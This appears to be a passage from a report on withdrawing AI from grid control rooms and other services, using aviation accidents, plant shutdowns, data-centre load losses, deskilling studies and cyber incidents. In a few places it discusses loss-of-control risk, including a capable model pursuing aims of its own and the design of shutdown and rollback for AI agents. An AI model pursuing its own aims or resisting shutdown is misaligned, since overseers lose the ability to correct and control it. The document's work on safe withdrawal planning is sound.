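On a modern Airbus, computers interpret the pilot's movements of the sidestick according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, they block commands that would stall the aircraft, overstress it or bank it too steeply. If the computers lose data from certain sensors, or the readings conflict, they switch to alternate law, which removes some of those protections. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick. At each step the aircraft can still fly, but the crew has more to do and less protection from mistakes.

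Air France flight 447 shows that a correct step down in automation can still end in a crash. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the speed readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped to alternate law. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. Alternate law only sounded a warning about a manoeuvre that normal law would have limited. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

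The flight computers had selected a reasonable control law for the information they had, but they handed control to the pilots in cruise at night, without notice and with doubtful instruments. A utility that plans a withdrawal can avoid those conditions, but one whose AI switches itself off after detecting a fault may not be able to.

A crew can also cause the step down to a lower level of automation. On AirAsia flight 8501 in December 2014, a fault message about the rudder kept returning. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew had probably reset two flight computers by pulling their circuit breakers, as the captain had seen a technician do on the ground a few days earlier. The reset disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into alternate law. The aircraft rolled steeply, climbed and stalled, and all 162 people on board died. Instructions for switching off a system have to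 state the conditions in which staff may do it, because a step that is harmless on the ground can be dangerous in flight.

### Shutting down a process plant in order

A chemical reactor can be more dangerous while it is stopping than while it is running. Many reactions give off heat, and they keep doing so after operators stop adding ingredients. When an operator decides to stop, or a safety system detects excessive temperature or pressure, a typical shutdown first cuts off the ingredients and the heating. Stirring and cooling continue until the mixture is too cold to react by itself. Operators then stop the stirrer, release the remaining pressure and seal the vessel. Interlocks can enforce this order, for example by keeping the stirrer on until the temperature is low enough.

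Workers at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, stopped a batch partway through on the morning of 10 July 1976 because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the heating and then the stirrer, and left the hot mixture without cooling. According to the usual explanation, the hot upper wall of the vessel warmed the top layer of liquid, and with the stirrer off, the heat stayed in that layer and started a runaway reaction. More than six hours later, a safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns.

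Cooling and stirring must be shut off last because they keep the rest of the shutdown safe. In a control room, the equivalent is the system that shows staff the state of the grid. An operator who removes it first cannot see the effect of any later step.

### Shedding load as frequency falls

If a shortage of generation pulls a grid's frequency down too far, more generators disconnect, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding interrupts this by disconnecting customers in blocks. Relays in substations measure the frequency locally, so the first steps don't need a control centre, communications or AI. In continental Europe, the rules require relays to disconnect demand in at least six steps, starting with 5 per cent at 49 hertz and reaching a total of about 45 per cent by 48 hertz.

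Suppose a grid serving 30,000 megawatts of demand suddenly loses 3,500 megawatts of generation and has no reserves. At 49 hertz, the first block disconnects 1,500 megawatts of demand. The grid is still 2,000 megawatts short, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. The second block, 8 per cent of the original demand, removes another 2,400 megawatts. Supply now exceeds demand, the frequency recovers, and the other blocks stay connected. The grid stabilises with 13 per cent of its demand disconnected, and operators reconnect those customers once they find more generation.

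In the blackout of April 2025, relays in Spain and Portugal shed load as designed but could not prevent the collapse. They responded to frequency, but the problem was high voltage, which removing demand tends to push higher. A plan for withdrawing AI could make the same mistake if it used one figure, such as forecast error, to decide when to remove the next system.

### Why operators cannot drop AI computing load at will

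A few AI data centres use as much power as a city, so disconnecting them could help with load shedding. But a sudden loss of demand also disturbs the grid, so a government that ordered a large AI system to stop could not assume that the drop in demand would be harmless.

The loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia on 10 July 2024 began when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from surges, failed. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how automatic switches kept trying to restore the line and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The utility's equipment worked properly and disconnected no customers, but the data centres' own controls moved them to backup power.

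Some of those controls count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, disconnect the data centre from the grid until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which support voltage, to lower it. Each data centre's settings were sensible on their own, but so many data centres used similar settings that their combined disconnection caused a new disturbance.

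A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor came loose on another line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation from the regional grid operator PJM, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. That was more than a fifth of the demand in the local utility's area. The demand left the grid in two waves. The first raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second, of roughly 1,100 megawatts, about a minute later. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*).

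Regulators are now writing rules for these customers. NERC (2026) noted in an alert that planning studies had not predicted such losses, and found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. In July, Patel (2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*) reported that FERC had since ordered NERC to write mandatory standards. The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

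NERC's first phase covers conditions for connecting to the grid and data for computer models. Wharton says it omits minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance, which NERC expects to add in 2027. PJM wants to move sooner. Its proposal, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), would apply such requirements to new sites from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. Limits on how fast a site may raise or lower its demand will come later.

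Those limits matter most for withdrawing AI. In the Virginia events, the computers kept running on batteries and generators, so neither was an AI shutdown. But a deliberate shutdown could remove the same amount of demand just as quickly, and rules for riding through faults would not prevent it. If the grid could adjust to a change of 100 megawatts a minute, safely closing 4,000 megawatts of data centres would take 40 minutes. *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that large computing loads may cause similar problems when they return to the grid.

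Reducing the servers' power demand in stages need not delay an urgent order to stop a model. A developer could cut off access to the model at once and keep the servers busy with other work while lowering their power demand on a schedule agreed with the grid operator. An order to cut the power immediately would remove that option.

### A procedure for staged withdrawal

The procedure below combines features of these designs. No utility has tested it as a whole.

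The operator starts with an inventory that lists each AI system, what it produces, how much authority it has, who can switch it off and what would replace it. The last two entries are easy to leave blank. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined published safety plans for AI coding agents inside AI companies. It found that the plans named who could expand an agent's use before an audit was complete, but not who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned that job privately, but a utility's staff need to know whom to call.

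The next step is to draw a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each item to whatever it needs. The graph has to cover the fallbacks as well as the AI systems, because a fallback may need different things from the system it replaces. For example, an AI scheduler might read an AI forecast directly, while the engineers who replace it need a conventional forecast and a telephone.

Staff follow the graph from the bottom up to start the fallbacks, as in a black start. They then follow it from the top down to switch off the AI systems, so that no remaining AI system loses an input it was built to use. The old and new versions of a function may run side by side for a while. With this sequence, no fallback relies on something that staff have already removed.

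Sometimes two fallbacks each need the other to start, so no starting order works. The operator then has to add a source of information that uses no AI and depends on neither fallback, much as a black-start unit supplies the first power to a dead grid.

Before switching a system off, staff reduce its authority until it can only advise. Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for restoring or reconfiguring a service even outside a shutdown, because mistakes in those tasks can do serious harm. Reducing authority first also avoids a hazard identified by Carlucci and colleagues, in which a stop command interrupts a task after its destructive step but before its constructive one. For example, an agent stopped after opening one breaker but before closing another could leave a district without power. Staff should let the agent finish the sequence or take it over themselves, unless they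 suspect that the sequence itself is harmful.

The operator then withdraws the AI from one region at a time, starting where a mistake would affect the fewest customers. After each step, the plan stops at a hold point until staff have met a stated test. Each hold point needs a named person who can refuse to continue, and a deadline late enough for the test to include difficult conditions such as a winter evening, since results from a quiet weekend show little about how staff would manage then.

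Finally, the plan includes conditions for returning control to the AI. If the thresholds for switching it off and back on are the same, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. The return condition should therefore be stricter: staff have found and fixed the fault, the AI has run alongside the fallback without control for a set period, and a named person has approved its return. If the operator withdrew the AI because an attacker had compromised it, staff cannot go back to it at any hold point and have to reduce the work instead, for example by cancelling planned maintenance.

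### Five functions in a grid control room

Suppose a control room uses AI to sort alarms, forecast load, schedule generation, advise on switching and produce a network picture showing which lines are live and how heavily loaded they are. The scheduler sends instructions to power stations by itself, while the other four systems only inform staff. The times below are invented.

| Function | Fallback | What the fallback needs | Time to start |
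|---|---|---|---|
| Network picture | Conventional estimation software | A list of failed sensors, from the alarms | 10 minutes |
| Alarm sorting | Rule-based alarms and extra staff | The network picture | 10 minutes |
| Load forecast | Conventional statistical model | Meter readings and a weather forecast | 15 minutes |
| Generation scheduling | Conventional solver | The network picture and load forecast | 15 minutes |
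| Switching advice | Engineers with written procedures | The network picture, alarms and schedule | 15 minutes |

Building the network picture and sorting the alarms each depend on the other. The estimation software needs to know which sensors have failed, and staff sorting alarms need the network picture to tell a failed sensor from a dead line. Field crews therefore read the breaker positions and meters at the main substations and report them by radio, which takes 20 minutes. Staff can then identify the failed sensors without the alarms.

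In a planned withdrawal, staff start all five fallbacks and run them beside the AI before they remove anything. They then follow these steps:

| Step | What staff switch off | Test at the hold point | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching advice, one district at a time | Engineers complete 20 switching orders, including an unplanned one | A second engineer finds an unsafe order |
| 2 | Generation scheduling, after a week in which staff approve each instruction | Reserves stay adequate for two weeks | Reserves fall below the required level |
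| 3 | Load forecast | Reserves cover the forecast errors through a cold or hot spell | Errors exceed the reserves |
| 4 | Alarm sorting and network picture together, one district at a time | Staff find every simulated fault within five minutes | Staff miss a simulated fault |

The plan withdraws scheduling and forecasting together because each uses the other's output. They come last for the same reason that cooling does in a chemical plant. They cannot be withdrawn district by district, since supply has to match demand across the whole grid, so the plan reduces the scheduler's authority instead.

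An emergency leaves no time to withdraw the systems in stages. If all five shut down at once with no fallback running, the crews' readings arrive after 20 minutes, the network picture after 30 and the alarms after 40. The forecast is ready after 15 minutes, but scheduling also needs the network picture and is not ready until 45. Switching is ready last, after 60 minutes, so the handover time for the full set is an hour, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. A faster forecast would not shorten it, because scheduling would still have to wait for the network picture. If the utility always kept the conventional network picture, alarms and forecast running beside the AI, the handover time would be 30 minutes.

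### A constraint on new deployments

A withdrawal plan is of little use if the deployment has already made it impossible to remove the AI. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent safe rollback (returning to an earlier working arrangement) or emergency shutdown at any point. If such a dependency appears, the company must restore its ability to roll back before the AI may continue any action that affects safety.

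They wrote this for coding agents inside an AI company, where managers can usually pause the work. A grid operator that discovers such a dependency may be unable to comply, because the AI's safety-related actions keep the service running. For infrastructure, the constraint works best when applied before the AI goes live and before each later change that would remove part of the fallback. A utility could apply it by keeping its conventional estimation software until another method that needs no AI can do the same job. Staffing decisions would need the same check, since dismissing the last engineers who can write switching orders also prevents rollback.

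### A weaker model or a fallback without AI

The constraint doesn't specify what the operator should go back to. One option is an older or weaker AI model, which costs little to keep available. A supplier can redirect requests to it within seconds, and staff keep their usual screens and most of the quality. If the worry is that a very capable model is pursuing aims of its own, a weaker one may also be less able to cause harm.

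The other option is a fallback that doesn't depend on AI, which costs more and usually delivers less but survives faults that AI models share. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) observes that adding redundant computers leaves a system vulnerable to correlated faults and design flaws, which are common in components that learn. Slides by Foo summarise a related point from Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

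The Boeing 777's backup used the older control laws of the 747, which were a good backup because engineers understood them thoroughly. This precedent does not support using an older, weaker neural network as a backup, because nobody can check the network's behaviour in the same way. Even with a long service record, it would not be simple in Sha's sense.

Suppose a weaker model delivers 90 per cent of the normal service, but in three withdrawals out of ten it has the same fault as the model it replaces and delivers nothing. An AI-independent fallback always delivers 60 per cent. The weaker model's average is slightly higher, at 63 per cent, but if the minimum acceptable service is 50 per cent, only the AI-independent fallback always meets it. An operator with both can use the weaker model when it works and the AI-independent fallback when it does not, which gives an average of 81 per cent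 and never less than 60.

Keeping both a weaker model and an AI-independent fallback works only if staff can quickly tell whether the weaker model shares the fault. When they can't tell, they should go straight to the AI-independent fallback. They also have to practise using it, because they will rarely need it if the weaker model handles every minor problem.

An AI-independent fallback is therefore most justified for functions that the minimum service requires. In the control room above, those are the network picture, the alarms, a basic schedule and the ability to switch a line safely. A weaker model is good enough for work that can wait, such as reviewing next month's maintenance requests. A utility could also reasonably use a weaker model for the load forecast on ordinary days, provided that its conventional forecast is already running when that model must be withdrawn too.

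## Studies of people who lose an automated aid

The procedure for staged withdrawal assumes that engineers can write switching orders, and staff can sort alarms, once the AI is off. People who have let a machine do this work may have lost some of their skill, which a few weeks of practice might restore. Staff who joined after the machine was installed may never have learned the work and would have to start from the beginning. Studies of "deskilling" often treat losing a skill, recovering it and never acquiring it as one problem, although each calls for a different fallback plan.

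### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on the problem in process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes over the routine work on which the operator used to practise. Operators are therefore less skilled when they have to take control, which is usually after something has gone wrong and the job has become harder than normal.

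An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings above and below the target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections.

Even skilled operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine without warning has no such time. A withdrawal plan that includes only the 15 minutes needed to start a conventional forecast therefore leaves too little time for the handover, unless the person who will use the forecast has been following the grid.

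Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The paper contains no experiment, but later researchers tested parts of its argument.

### Losing track of the system

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the program failed, those who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from working on the problem to following the program. Skills have little time to fade in a laboratory, so the delays probably had more to do with attention than with forgetting. An operator whose skills are intact could therefore have the same trouble on the first day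 without AI.

A later experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), also staged failures at various levels of automation. People recovered worse when the automation had been carrying out actions for them, but recovery did not worsen steadily as the level of automation rose.

Such experiments are small, so it helps to look at many together. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and checked whether people performed better or worse as it did more. The results are rank correlations, which run from −1 (every increase in automation goes with a lower score) to 1 (every increase goes with a higher one).

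| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen it after a failure. The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that interprets information with automation that also chooses what to do, where the correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure.

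If the boundary is real, moving an AI from acting to advising during a staged withdrawal would make it safer to remove, but would not give engineers back the practice of working out the answer themselves. An AI that recommends which breaker to open has already chosen the action, even if a person gives the order. Engineers would regain that practice only if the AI showed them the state of the grid without recommending an action.

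Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, although the pattern did not seem to differ in those that used professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The meta-analysis also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it can't show how much worse a grid operator would do.

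### Airline pilots in a simulator

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, sometimes without telling the pilots.

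The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls switched off, they strayed from the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and missed the assigned altitude on five. They controlled their speed less reliably, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions on the missed approach, the busiest part of the flight.

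The 16 pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the route and sets up each leg. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors that Casner and colleagues recorded. Most of the pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

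Instrument faults produced a similar result. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and those five strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading became false, a fault like the one that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

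Lack of practice alone does not explain why the pilots' navigation had suffered badly and their flying had not. Only two of them said they even sometimes practised with all the flying aids off, and none practised the older way of navigating. Attention may be part of the explanation. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in those errors. This is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who were struggling for other reasons might also have been more distracted.

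Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their results show what experienced pilots could not do in 2014, but not how much their skills had declined. In their model of declining capability, Park and colleagues treat a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of capability, which assumes a decline that Casner's experiment did not measure.

### Doctors who stop using AI

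Some of the most direct evidence on modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they used AI for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. Allowing for chance, the drop could have been between about 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

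The AI may not have caused the decline in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less attentive, and the software may have made up for about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with AI and without it.

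Ynetnews adds that the centres randomly assigned the later patients to examinations with or without AI. The 25.3 and 22.4 per cent figures can therefore be compared fairly, but the claim of lost skill rests on comparing 28.4 with 22.4 per cent, and patients were not randomly assigned to those two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes evidence from before-and-after studies like this one as a "signal" that needs further testing.

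A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
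|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its original rate, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients in the less experienced group. Six of the 13 doctors then did worse than at the start, five did better and two did the same.

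Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors less attentive, the effect may wear off once they know that they will get no prompts. That would reassure anybody planning a withdrawal, but the trial can't confirm it. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so their detection may have fallen and recovered, or never fallen. An average over the whole last phase could also hide poor detection in the first fortnight, when a service that has just withdrawn its AI would be most at risk.

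The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their result also offers limited reassurance, because the trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was withdrawn.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and Ide, in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could mask a loss of skill. Together, these studies suggest that months of using AI are unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors, but a temporary loss remains quite possible.

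### Whether newcomers learn the skill

Experienced doctors learned to find growths before they had AI, but *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were still learning. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 and some without, and then took an exam without a chatbot. Compared with students who had practised without one, those who had used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used it as a "crutch".

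Other students used a version that gave hints but not answers. Compared with students who had no chatbot, they did 127 per cent better in practice sessions and about as well in the exam. This version avoided most of the harm, but its gain in practice did not carry over to the exam either.

Trainee endoscopists seem to have done better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised examinations. In their first 1,000 unsupervised examinations without AI, the doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because they had learned from frequent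 alerts to look carefully.

With 6,000 patients, chance differences between patients are unlikely to explain the gap. But each group had only three doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of it, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training.

The two results are compatible because the two kinds of AI left different work to the learner. The endoscopy software marked a spot on the screen, and the trainee still had to steer the camera, examine the spot and decide what it was, whereas the ordinary chatbot could supply the whole answer. A new grid operator might likewise learn from an AI that highlights an unusual reading, but learn very little from one that writes the switching order. If so, the earlier model of operator numbers, in which no replacement can run the grid by hand, is too pessimistic for the first kind of AI and about right for the second.

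### How often people need to practise

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who taught people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. Their instrument scanning and handling of the controls had held up well, but their mental arithmetic, recognition of abnormal situations and memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. The physical skills needed thorough training and then occasional practice, while the mental skills needed frequent practice however well people had learned them.

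American flying rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but may not fly on instruments after a gap of more than six months.

Control-room work consists largely of the skills that faded: recalling the order of steps, keeping track of what has changed and spotting a false reading. Six months is therefore a more sensible starting interval for practice without AI than the yearly restoration training that NERC requires. However, regulators chose six months for pilots, and the skills in the 1971 experiment had already faded after four. Practice every three months would be manageable. A utility that gives each of 60 operators a half-day session every three months would run 240 sessions a year, or about one every working day, if operators train alone, and 60 a year if they train in crews of four.

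Some skills last longer. Anaesthetists in a 2011 study by Boet and colleagues retained their skill in a complex procedure for at least a year after one session on a realistic simulator. The ability to carry out a fixed procedure is probably easier to retain than the ability to work out which procedure applies.

Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulators where that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that simulators running on ordinary computers may be enough for the mental side of flying. A utility could therefore rehearse much of its fallback on ordinary computers.

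The content of a drill matters as well as its frequency. The pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their airline training handled the simulator faults no better than those who reported no such practice. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which pilots learn to recognise. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and advised teaching general strategies by giving trainees problems that only the trainer knows about. For a control room, this means running drills without telling staff which system will fail or which reading will be false.

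Watching the AI work is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens, and observed that operators told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Casner and colleagues were unsure whether training could make pilots better monitors. Operators would get more practice if they had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, as some already do when checking a computer's work, though this would use up some of the time the AI saves.

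### From one person to a control room

Nearly all these results concern individuals. Casner and colleagues put a second pilot in the simulator but told that pilot not to point out problems, as a real colleague would be expected to. In a control room, one operator who still checks the other instruments could catch a mistake that the others miss. This is less likely if the whole shift learned the job with the same AI, because everyone may then miss the same thing.

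Most of the periods of use were also short. The students had four practice sessions, the Polish doctors a few months with AI and the experienced Norwegians roughly half a year. The pilots had spent most of their careers with automation, but nobody had tested them at the start. A utility that has used AI for ten years is well outside the range of the medical studies, and its staff could cope worse without it than any of these doctors did.

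A service can also end up with too few people, as with California's outage reviews, even if each of them keeps the skill. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI cut the scan-reading workload by 44 per cent and helped radiologists find more cancers. If a screening service reduced its radiologists' hours to match and then had to withdraw the AI, the remaining radiologists would each have to read nearly 80 per cent more scans than before, and practice would not make up for the shortage of staff.

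## Case reports: services that lost digital control and ran by hand

Studies of pilots and doctors mostly test one person at a time, while accidents and attacks give some idea of how a whole organisation copes without its usual tools. In the six cases below, companies and public services lost computers they relied on, and either worked by hand or stopped. The computers ran mostly conventional software rather than AI, but the cases still show how long a handover can take and how much of a service people can keep going.

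### Six services without their computers

On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen credentials to open breakers remotely at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, cutting off about 225,000 customers. At one of the three, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations lost power for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Crews restored supply by switching the substations by hand on site. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, describes how the attackers tried to slow the repair by wiping control computers, disabling the devices that linked substations to the control room, and scheduling the servers' backup power to switch off. Two months after the attack, all three companies were still running under constraints.

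Ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, struck the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. Hydro (2019) announced the same day that it had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. Four of its five business areas kept production close to normal with labour-intensive workarounds. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, presses aluminium into shapes. A week after the attack it was producing 70 to 80 per cent of its usual output, except for its Building Systems unit, which was almost at a standstill (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26*). Two days later, Building Systems had reached 40 to 50 per cent (Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*). Hydro reported that by 5 April the unit was at about 75 per cent and the rest of Extruded Solutions at about 90, with many workarounds still in use. Hydro's *Fourth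 quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* put the cost for the year at 650 to 750 million kroner.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers on 7 May 2021. The company shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread to its controls. Three days later, it announced that it was running one line, from North Carolina to Maryland, by hand while stocks lasted. By 11 May, it had delivered about 967,000 barrels since the shutdown, roughly a tenth of its usual deliveries at about 2.5 million barrels a day. The company began restarting the whole system on 12 May and needed several more days to return to normal.

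Ireland's public health service, the HSE, switched off all its computer systems on 14 May 2021 to contain another ransomware attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and worked with pen and paper. Emergency care continued, but appointments fell by up to 80 per cent in some areas. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned, reports that the attackers handed over a decryption key after six days, but that the HSE needed until 21 September to decrypt all its servers and restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

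The security company CrowdStrike caused an even wider failure by accident on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million devices by then, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Doctors' practices in England used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Many organisations recovered within a day or two, but Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

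In the most recent case, the US air traffic control network failed on 13 November 2026. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the network and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct long-distance flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

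Accounts of the cause differ. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install new equipment in Arkansas on 21 October. He said the technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through, setting off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network (NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026)). *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent move from copper to fibre, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it.

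Several other outages occurred within days of the grounding. Microsoft had one on 11 November, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on the 17th. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies say there is no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to security patches that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped to find flaws. If so, AI contributed only indirectly, by giving people more flaws to patch in a hurry.

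The table compares the six cases. Its last column gives the time until the normal tools were back, which can be much longer than the handover.

| Case | What failed or went offline | What still worked | Handover time | Service kept | Time without normal tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
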